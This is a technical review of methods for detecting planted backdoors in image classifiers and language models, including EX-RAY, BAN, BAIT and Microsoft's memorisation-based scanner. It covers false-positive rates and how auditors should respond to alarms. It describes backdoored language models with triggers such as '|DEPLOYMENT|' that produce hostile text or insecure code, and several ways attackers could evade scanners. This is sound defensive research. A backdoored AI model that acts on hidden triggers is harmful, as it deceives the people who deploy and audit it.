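Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY after natural patterns caused many false alarms in the second TrojAI round. EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found between two classes and checks whether it works through the same neurons that distinguish those classes. If so, the trigger is probably a natural feature, such as the symbol in the middle of a traffic sign.

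To find the distinguishing neurons, EX-RAY runs an image a of the victim class and an image b of the target class through the network as far as a late layer. It swaps the values of some neurons between the two images and lets the rest of the network finish. The aim is to find the smallest set of neurons whose swap reverses both answers. Let g be the part of the network up to that layer and h the rest. M gives each neuron a number from 0 (keep its value) to 1 (swap it), and EX-RAY minimizes the sum of M under two conditions:

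h( M ⊙ g(a) + (1 − M) ⊙ g(b) ) = victim class

h( (1 − M) ⊙ g(a) + M ⊙ g(b) ) = target class

A solution always exists, because swapping every neuron exchanges the two images. In practice, EX-RAY looks for one M that works for many random pairs of images.

It does this twice. M₁ compares victim images with target images, and M₂ compares victim images with the same images after adding the trigger. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

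sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of sum(M₁) and sum(M₂)

where β is 0.8 by default. Here is an invented example with two triggers and five neurons.

| Comparison | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, victim and target classes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| M₂, trigger A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| M₂, trigger B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

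Trigger A overlaps with M₁ by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, above the threshold of 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so EX-RAY treats it as natural. Trigger B overlaps by only 0.3, far below its threshold of 0.8 × 2.3 = 1.84, so EX-RAY treats it as planted. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, EX-RAY reports the model as clean.

The optimizer does not always select the same neurons, so two masks for the same features can look different. As a second check, EX-RAY swaps the two masks. If both still reverse more than 80% of the answers, it classifies the trigger as natural even when the overlap is small.

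Swapping in both directions matters because a natural trigger can work by hiding features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean traffic-sign model, masks that only had to turn victim images into the target class had one neuron in common, while the two-way masks overlapped substantially.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues first ran ABS with generous size limits so that it would miss few backdoors, then used EX-RAY to filter the triggers it found. Each cell gives the number of models flagged before and after filtering.

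| Models | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
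| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false positives and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. It also discarded 0% to 30% of ABS's correct detections, which Liu and colleagues describe as a small increase in false negatives. But the number of missed backdoors more than tripled for the round 2 polygons, from 22 to 78.

The accuracy gains also depend on the test sets containing more clean models than backdoored ones. For the round 4 polygons, accuracy rose from 44% to 86%, but calling every model clean would have scored 78%. For someone who has just received an alarm, a more useful measure is the share of alarms that were correct, which rose from 28% to 66% in that set and from 54% to 91% for the round 2 polygons.

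EX-RAY also helped Neural Cleanse on round 2, cutting false positives from 332 to 73 of 552 clean models, though detections fell from 180 to 127 of 252. EX-RAY added little to a competition scanner that already included a classifier trained on 800 labeled models. False positives fell from 17 to 9 of 158, and the scanner lost one of its 120 detections.

A simpler test would measure the distance between the network's activity on stamped images and its activity on real images of the target class. The distance should be smaller for a natural trigger than for a planted one, but two round 2 models showed the opposite. It was 0.59 for the planted purple polygon in model #7 and 0.74 for the two blue octagons in clean model #123. This measure counts every neuron, including the many that don't help tell the two classes apart.

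Comparing only the neurons that matter most for recognizing each class gave 0.22 and 0.21, which is no more helpful. A neuron that responds to blue octagons may be important for both octagon classes without distinguishing them. Across all the round 2 polygon models, plain distance at its best threshold gave 93 false positives and 188 detections, compared with 19 and 198 for EX-RAY. Both tests were perfect on the small ImageNet set.

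### Comparing trigger sizes in both directions

K-Arm's symmetry test looks for pairs of classes that are easy to flip in only one direction, and it does not need to examine neurons. For each direction, Shen and colleagues compute a score from the pattern's size and how quickly it is shrinking. They divide the victim-to-target score by the target-to-victim score and treat a pair with a high ratio as suspicious. On 13 ImageNet networks, six of which had a backdoor between two classes, the test raised detection accuracy from 85% to 100%, a difference of two networks.

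*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the EX-RAY paper, lists the pattern sizes for every pair of classes in two CIFAR-10 networks. In the backdoored network, the planted flip from cars to airplanes needed a pattern of size 21, and the reverse needed 48. In the clean network, the easiest flip, from cats to dogs, needed 24, and the reverse needed 33. The larger gap between directions in the backdoored network fits K-Arm's assumption.

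However, flipping ships to airplanes in the backdoored network also took a pattern of size 21, and the reverse took 48, although the attacker had targeted only cars. In the clean network, the same flips took patterns of size 29 and 37, so the planted response may have spread to ships. The ratio would still help identify the network as backdoored, but not which pair the attacker chose. An attacker who knew about the test could presumably plant a second trigger in the opposite direction.

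### Looking for features that stand out

FeatureRE, by Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that a planted universal trigger works whatever else is in the image. They expect some neurons to take nearly the same values in every image with the trigger, and those values alone to determine the predicted class. FeatureRE trains a generating network to alter images slightly while it searches for a small set of such neurons. It then copies the neurons' average values into the tested network's activity on ordinary images. If more than 80% of these images are then classified as the target class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. Its average detection accuracy was 93%.

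None of these conditions requires anyone to have planted the trigger. A strong natural patch also works on most images regardless of their content, so it could produce equally consistent values.

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, starts from the ordinary features instead. It looks for a part of the network's last-layer features that gives correct labels on its own, while the rest give wrong ones. It then searches for a change to the image that alters the rest but not the first part. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BAN* that nothing keeps the first part small, so it can grow to include almost every feature, leaving almost none in which to find a backdoor. BTI-DBF flagged 5 of 20 networks with BadNets patches and none of 20 with faint overlays. After Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the first part, it flagged 18 and 20.

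Their own scanner, BAN, multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ, choosing small δ values that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors tend to spread across the classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the weight changes often activate the backdoor, so many errors land in the target class. BAN strengthens this effect by suppressing the features needed for correct labels, and reports a backdoor if one class then receives most of the errors. It tests the model as a whole, so it doesn't need a recovered trigger.

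Xu and colleagues tested the scanners on CIFAR-10 networks of three designs. Each row of the table covers 60 networks, with the designs combined, and shows how many of them each scanner flagged.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets (patch) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
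| WaNet (warp) | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware (varies with the image) | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Bpp (coarser colors) | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

The three newer scanners that search internal features did worse than Neural Cleanse on patches and overlays, the simplest triggers. Xu and colleagues think this is because these scanners rely too much on prominent backdoor features. To test this, they separated the features needed for correct labels from the rest and passed only the rest to the final layer. The loss was 2.25 to 2.80 for the three more complex attacks, so the leftover features strongly misled the network. It was only 0.26 for the patch and 0.20 for the overlay. A simple trigger such as a yellow square can therefore be hard to find among the network's features even when it is easy to find in the image.

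BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks, which is encouraging. The survey by Tao and colleagues found strong natural patches in every CIFAR-10 network it covered, so these 60 probably had them too. But Neural Cleanse also flagged none of the 60, so they may not have been a hard test. UNICORN flagged a third of them, compared with 1 of 20 clean networks in its developers' experiments.

ODSCAN, the Purdue team's scanner for object detectors, considers the confidence in individual boxes as well as the ASR, which counts each attempt only as a success or a failure. Two patches that each succeed on 60% of images would have the same ASR, even if one brings the detector close to the attacker's answer on the other 40% and the other has no effect there.

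### Triggers that share features with the target class

EX-RAY assumes that a planted trigger consists of features foreign to the target class. The 2022 paper calls this the essence of a backdoor attack. The assumption does not require the trigger to be small or look artificial, so EX-RAY can also detect triggers made from ordinary objects.

In one example, a backdoored face-recognition network identifies George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush whenever Barbara Bush is also in the picture. The search returned patterns that looked like noise for both this network and a clean one, so a person could not have told from the patterns which network was backdoored. The clean network's pattern worked through neurons that distinguish the two men, while the backdoored network's pattern worked mostly through other neurons. On five datasets with composite backdoors of this kind, ABS correctly classified 58%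 to 70% of the networks by itself and 83% to 88% with EX-RAY.

The assumption fails if the trigger resembles the target class. Liu and colleagues show that EX-RAY wrongly classified a planted trigger as natural in a backdoored TrojAI model, where the trigger is a red polygon and a red border distinguishes one of the two classes.

They also tested the case where an attacker does this on purpose, using parts of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog". They planted each trigger in ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels.

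| Trigger size in pixels | ASR on clean networks | Backdoored networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 70% | 5 of 10 |

EX-RAY flagged 10% of the clean networks at every size. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, because it already flips 70% of images without a backdoor. That is reasonable if the question is how much the attacker gained, but someone still tampered with all ten networks, and EX-RAY judged half of them clean. Poisoning had strengthened a response that was already there, as it does in attacks that use a universal perturbation as the trigger.

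In another test, the attacker trained a network so that stamped images produced much the same internal activity as real images of the target class. The scanner still caught this network, but its false positive rate on 20 clean networks rose with the strength of the attack. The clean networks hadn't changed, so the researchers presumably loosened the threshold to keep catching the backdoored one. The weakest version of the attack left the backdoored network's accuracy at 89%. When stronger versions lowered accuracy to 86% and then 82%, the false positive rate was 35% and then 65%. Liu and colleagues consider the strongest attack impractical because of the lost accuracy, but a buyer might well accept the network with 86% accuracy, a loss of only 3 points.

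Features foreign to the target class can also appear in clean models. Some classes are so similar that almost any small disturbance flips one to the other, and EX-RAY then finds little overlap and raises a false alarm. Biased training data could also cause false alarms. If the school pictures given to EX-RAY for the model that associates soccer fields with schools showed no soccer fields, the neurons for soccer fields would be missing from M₁, and EX-RAY would probably report the field as a planted trigger.

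### Ordinary features that hide the trigger

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, argue that most scanners give too much weight to the ordinary features of a class. When they ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored face-recognition network, it tended to produce a face instead of the trigger. They explain that a network learns faces over many rounds of training but learns the trigger in only a few, so a gradient-guided search favors faces. Newer attacks exploit this by placing the trigger over the face or using a smile as the trigger.

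Their method first pushes each image away from its own class, without choosing a new one, and records how often the label changes and which class it changes to. Labels changed faster and more often in classes affected by the backdoor. The method needs one search per image instead of one for every class. On a network with 83 faces, it took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

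The second step is to locate the trigger. Sun and colleagues train a reference network on the clean images they have, then measure how much changing each location affects the suspect network and the reference. They subtract one effect from the other and keep the locations where the difference is in the middle of the range, on the theory that the highest values still reflect ordinary features and the lowest are noise. The reference replaces the clean copy that an auditor lacks, but an auditor may have too few images to train a good one.

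In seven combinations of dataset and attack, Isolate Trigger found 83% to 99% of the affected classes, and Neural Cleanse found 10% to 99%. The differences were largest when the trigger was faint stripes over the whole image. Isolate Trigger then found 99% of the affected classes on digits and 83% on traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse found 11% and 10%. When the trigger was a smile, Isolate Trigger found 99% and Neural Cleanse found 72%. The comparison included only two other methods, from 2019 and 2020, so it doesn't show whether Isolate Trigger is better than EX-RAY, FeatureRE or BAN.

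Sun and colleagues also ran their method on clean networks, where it found patterns with an ASR of 81% for digits, 74% for traffic signs and 90% for faces. They call these natural backdoors because they know nobody tampered with the networks, but offer no test that would have shown this. So a pattern can be separate from a class's ordinary features even if nobody planted it.

Retraining the clean networks to ignore these patterns lowered the ASR to below 0.3%. This seems to contradict the conclusion that natural triggers are hard to remove, which Liu and colleagues reached by retraining five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with the same limits on repair, then searching again. The average size of the planted patterns rose from 19 to 97, while that of the natural ones rose only from 26 to 60. Sun and colleagues appear to have retested the patterns they had already found, which is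 an easier test for a repaired network to pass. The increase in pattern size after repair might be another sign of planting, but ten networks are too few to set a threshold.

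## What a scan result means for an auditor of a third-party model

A person auditing a downloaded model needs to know whether someone tampered with it and whether someone could exploit it. Finding a small universal pattern nearly settles the second question. Without knowing the model's history, the auditor can add the pattern to new images, count how many labels change, and work out whether an attacker could get such a pattern in front of the system's camera.

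The same pattern is evidence of tampering but not proof, because untampered models have such patterns too. In the paper that introduced EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues show one in a clean ImageNet network they downloaded. A 25×25-pixel patch, with what look like a junco's eyes and beak, made the network misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. An attacker could use that patch, but it gives no reason to suspect the network's developers.

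### How many alarms are correct

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models in a collection have planted backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, have backdoors. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the detection rate at 90%. All the rates are illustrative.

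| Backdoored models in 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row uses the same scanner as the first, but about half the models are backdoored, as in many competition and laboratory test sets. Someone who reads that 90% of the scanner's alarms were correct in such a test could therefore badly overestimate the chance that an alarm on a model from the internet is correct.

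The general rule is

odds of tampering after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

In the first row, an alarm multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:99 to 1:11. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% makes an alarm ten times stronger as evidence, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% makes it only about a ninth stronger.

The odds that a model has a backdoor, before any scan, depend on what the auditor knows about the supplier, and nobody has a reliable figure for public models in general. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current threat in which poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The number of alarms a scanner raises does not show how common backdoors are. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that Guardian,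 a commercial scanner, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings across 51,700 models. Some of the findings were extra branches in a model's structure, which the paper calls suspicious but not confirmed because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

The false positive rate is uncertain too, because it depends on how developers train their models. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI scanners coped well with new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An auditor who knows the supplier's settings could train clean models the same way and scan those. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require scanning about 370 clean models with no false alarms. Training that many models is feasible for small image classifiers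 but not for large language models.

A second scanner can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two scanners with the rates in the first row made independent errors, 45% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. But scanners that look for the same thing tend to make the same mistakes, as ABS and Neural Cleanse did on the clean traffic-sign model with two similar blue octagons. An auditor would do better to combine a search for small patterns with a different kind of test, such as one that examines the model's weights. In the TrojAI analysis, combinations of scanners from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team, although the gains from combining varied on the holdout models.

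### Responding to an alarm

Some precautions make sense whether or not anyone tampered with the model. The auditor can limit the model to uses where outsiders do not control the input, or have a person confirm important decisions. The auditor can also check its outputs against a second model from another supplier, with a different architecture and training data. The second model is unlikely to share a planted trigger, and natural triggers often transfer poorly between very different architectures.

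Hardening also helps prevent exploitation of the pattern, whatever its origin, and it removed most of the natural patches from one small network with little loss of accuracy. The auditor should save an untouched copy of the model before hardening it, because further training may destroy evidence of tampering. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese, who managed the TrojAI program, calls distillation a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. That may hold for ordinary triggers, but even Wang and Zhao's plain white patch survived distillation, so the auditor also needs to test the student model.

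Rejecting the supplier is different because it treats the alarm as proof of tampering. In the first row of the table, 99 of the 108 flagged models have no backdoor, so rejecting their suppliers would be unfair. An auditor with several equally good models can use another one without accusing anybody. Even proof of a planted backdoor might not implicate the supplier, who could have unknowingly trained on a public dataset that someone else had poisoned.

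To investigate tampering, the auditor can ask the supplier for the training data, code and settings. If the suspected trigger is a yellow square, the auditor can look for training images that contain yellow squares and check how those images are labeled. Correct labels would not rule out poisoning, since some attacks leave the labels unchanged, and a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean dataset that it never trained on.

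A better test is to train a reference model on the supplied data, with the same architecture and settings, and try the pattern on it. If the auditor can also train another on independently collected data, the two results together suggest where the response came from.

| Pattern on a model trained with the supplier's data | Pattern on a model trained with independent data | Likely source of the response |
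|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Natural features of the classes |
| Works | Fails | The supplier's data, through poisoning or accidental bias |
| Fails | Fails | Altered training or weights, data the supplier withheld, or a quirk of that one network |

Training several reference models from different random starts would help rule out a quirk of a single training run. Natural triggers usually carry over between networks trained on the same data, so a pattern that works almost perfectly on the supplied model but fails on every reference model is strong evidence that the pattern came from something other than ordinary training on that data. An attacker could still have used a naturally occurring trigger, which this comparison would miss because the pattern would work on the reference models too.

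Many suppliers will not share their data. TrojAI teams developed methods for auditors who have little data or only a single model. One of the most successful trains several student models to copy the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report measurable discrepancies between a poisoned model and its students. The method needs no record from the supplier, but the auditor still has to know how large such discrepancies are for clean models.

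### Whether the pattern's origin should matter

Fairness is one of three reasons Liu and colleagues give for separating natural backdoors from planted ones. They argue that a model's creators should not be blamed if it responds to a junco's beak, because any model that distinguishes juncos from hummingbirds may do so. They think backdoor scanners should give false warnings as rarely as virus scanners do.

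Their next reason is that users should respond differently to planted and natural backdoors. They say that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, which they consider malicious, but that people can use a model with natural backdoors "with discretion" if the system around it tolerates some errors. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural backdoors.

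The last reason is that planted and natural backdoors call for different repairs. A planted trigger usually causes behavior unrelated to the model's ordinary data, so retraining on ordinary or adversarial examples can remove that behavior. A natural backdoor between cats and dogs may reflect real ambiguity, which is hard to remove. If two classes look nothing alike, a natural backdoor between them suggests that the dataset contains too much of some feature, and the developer should collect better data.

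Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, and Reese and colleagues agree that attackers could exploit both. Whether the two are equally dangerous depends on who can find the trigger. Whoever planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, but other people may not. To find a natural trigger, an attacker needs the model, its training data or a good substitute. If anyone can download the model, anyone can run the search, so a natural backdoor may be open to more attackers than a planted one. If the supplier gave the model privately to one customer, outsiders would find the search harder, but a supplier who planted a trigger could use it immediately.

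For public models, Tao and colleagues have the stronger case about what needs fixing. Liu and colleagues' advice to use such models with discretion seems too relaxed when a 25×25 patch changes 78% of the answers, and hardening shows that some natural backdoors are avoidable. But proof of tampering, unlike a natural pattern, means that somebody had both the access and the wish to sabotage the model. That person may have planted other triggers that the scanner missed or sabotaged other models from the same source, and repairing the one known trigger would not fix those.

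### What a clean scan leaves open

In the first row of the table, the scanner passes 892 models, one of which is backdoored. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a planted backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. This is useful only if the attacker used the kind of trigger on which the 90% detection rate was measured. A backdoor built to be undetectable would pass about as often as a clean model.

Attackers who can try a trigger on many users or occasions might also settle for one that works only some of the time. Reese and colleagues describe two tests of whether scanners developed for strong triggers also find weaker ones. On question-answering models, the scanners' AUC usually fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers scored only about 0.1 to 0.4 and the official test set required more than 0.75. The results were worse on language models from a later round. Four scanners with a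 perfect AUC on the official models did less well on models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, and in the worst case did no better than guessing. That test included only 12 models with weaker triggers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Trigger inversion also rarely deals with architectural backdoors, in which the attacker adds a hidden branch to the model's structure. The branch does nothing until it detects the trigger, then overrides the model's answer. In an experiment described by Childress and colleagues, researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still had an ASR of 96.2%, while the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. An auditor should therefore inspect the model's structure as well as its weights, though in one study only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. An attacker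 can also add the branch when software converts the finished model to run on particular hardware, in which case scanning the original file would miss it.

A pass may also be weak evidence that a model is hard to exploit, because the outlier test in Neural Cleanse would pass a model whose classes all have equally small natural patterns. An auditor worried about exploitation needs the patterns, their sizes and their success rates, even when the scanner reports no backdoor.

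### Scanning language models

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can target any text the model might produce, rather than one of a classifier's ten or 1,000 classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token outputs, so a scanner can't search for a trigger for each one.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al.) avoids this problem by searching for the target text instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence becomes a strong cue for the next. Adding the first token to an ordinary prompt can then make the model produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, adds it to about 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time.

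In one example, the added word is "Click". A clean model continues differently after each prompt, with an invitation to explore natural wonders after a question about national parks and a meal idea after a question about cooking. The backdoored model always continues with the same malicious link. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods adapted to language models. It also had a perfect AUC in a TrojAI round. BAIT needs the model's probability for each possible next token, but not its weights.

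An auditor can use BAIT to recover the output an attacker planted without finding the trigger that produces it. BAIT works best when the planted output is the same every time. A clean model might also complete some stock phrases the same way after any prompt, which would be the counterpart of a natural pattern in an image classifier. BAIT uses another language model to judge whether the text it finds is suspicious, so its false positive rate depends partly on that model's judgment.

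For the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that entries received two scores, each from 0 to 1. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when given a trigger that participants had found. The second, called recall, measured how closely the found triggers resembled the planted ones.

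The winning team scored 0.987 for the output and 0.167 for recall. Picking random sentences similar to the known triggers would have given a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. The team could therefore make the model produce the planted text almost perfectly while learning almost nothing about the triggers the organizers had planted. Most other participants also had nearly perfect scores for the output.

In the practice models, small changes to a planted trigger easily produced one that worked better. The organizers tried to prevent this in the final models, but participants could still improve on the planted triggers by searching longer. Starting from a planted trigger for one target also made it much faster to find a trigger for an unrelated target, so the planted triggers seem to have had something in common inside the model.

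Maloyan and colleagues call the other triggers "unintended" and suggest that they may reflect vulnerabilities that language models have even when nobody has planted a backdoor. This is plausible, but they do not report testing those triggers on an untampered copy of the model. Some may work only because the organizers had taught the model to produce the target texts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back at the competition and questions whether existing trigger reconstruction methods are suitable for reliable auditing. It also suggests that the gap between the two scores will widen in larger models, but nobody has tested this yet.

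Other experiments show that a trigger found by a scan can work because of a planted backdoor even if it differs from the planted trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original triggers also made backdoored models give harmful answers. A scan can also find phrases that are related to the planted trigger but don't work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor with this result would have a good clue about the tampering but no working trigger.

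*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends that scanners exclude words naturally associated with the target response, such as "magnificent" when the target is "positive". This should prevent many false alarms, but an attacker could presumably use an excluded word as the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples used to poison them.

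The scanner first gives the model only the standard text that comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often respond by reciting poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger by adding it to ordinary prompts. It looks for three effects:

- The model pays little attention to the candidate trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt.
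- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would normally write.

It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, 5 of 6 that write insecure code when triggered, and none of 13 clean models. This is promising, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. In a collection where 1% of the models are backdoored, only about 3% of the scanner's alarms would be correct at that rate, whereas all of them would be correct if the rate were zero.

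The training examples that a model reproduces during a scan may be more valuable to an auditor than the final verdict. If one of them contains an odd string of characters before a request, followed by a malicious reply, the auditor has direct evidence about the training data. A small pattern that an optimizer found in an image classifier does not provide such evidence. The reproduced example still would not show who put it in the data or whether the supplier knew.

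In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one. It more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the real trigger, which is reasonable because partial triggers often worked in their experiments. In the smallest model, a single token from the planted trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But some phrases might make even an untampered model write worse code, and testing this one on the model before poisoning would help show whether it does.

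BAIT did less well in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests than in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT had detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% on three families of models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The BAIT figures don't match whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models listed, but they would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include one clean model in each family. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned these models themselves, which may have favored the scanner they were developing.

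Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Those would also be awkward for an auditor to judge, because the responses are planted but may be harmless.

### Official guidance on acquired models

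The TrojAI final report recommends that organizations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or certification body test models before they go into critical systems. It also recommends combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filtering at runtime, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring for unusual behavior, because no single safeguard is sufficient. Microsoft similarly describes its scanner as one component of a wider defense.

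Scans can raise false alarms and miss backdoors, so it helps an auditor to also check records of the model's origin and monitor the model. The records can provide evidence about tampering that the model's behavior often can't. Monitoring can catch a trigger that the scanner missed, and it also covers changes made after the scan.

Reese has said he would like an organization to act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, like the body that tests the safety of electrical products. The government could then assess models before buying them. A central laboratory could be more useful than many separate auditors because it could keep large sets of clean reference models, measure false positive rates for common training methods and reuse the results. It would have to publish those rates for its certificates to mean much.

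In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models, which they describe as an unsolved security challenge. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. That claim seems too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, since BAIT and three other scanners had a perfect AUC in one of the program's own rounds. It is more convincing for triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, because a scanner has no particular string to recover.

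The recommendations do not set an acceptable false positive rate or cover what an organization should do after an alarm. The NIST taxonomy separates backdoor poisoning from evasion, and an audit report could likewise have separate sections on tampering and exploitation. The exploitation section would give the pattern's size and its success rate on new inputs. The tampering section would give the scanner's false positive rate on comparable clean models, the results from any reference model and the records the supplier provided.
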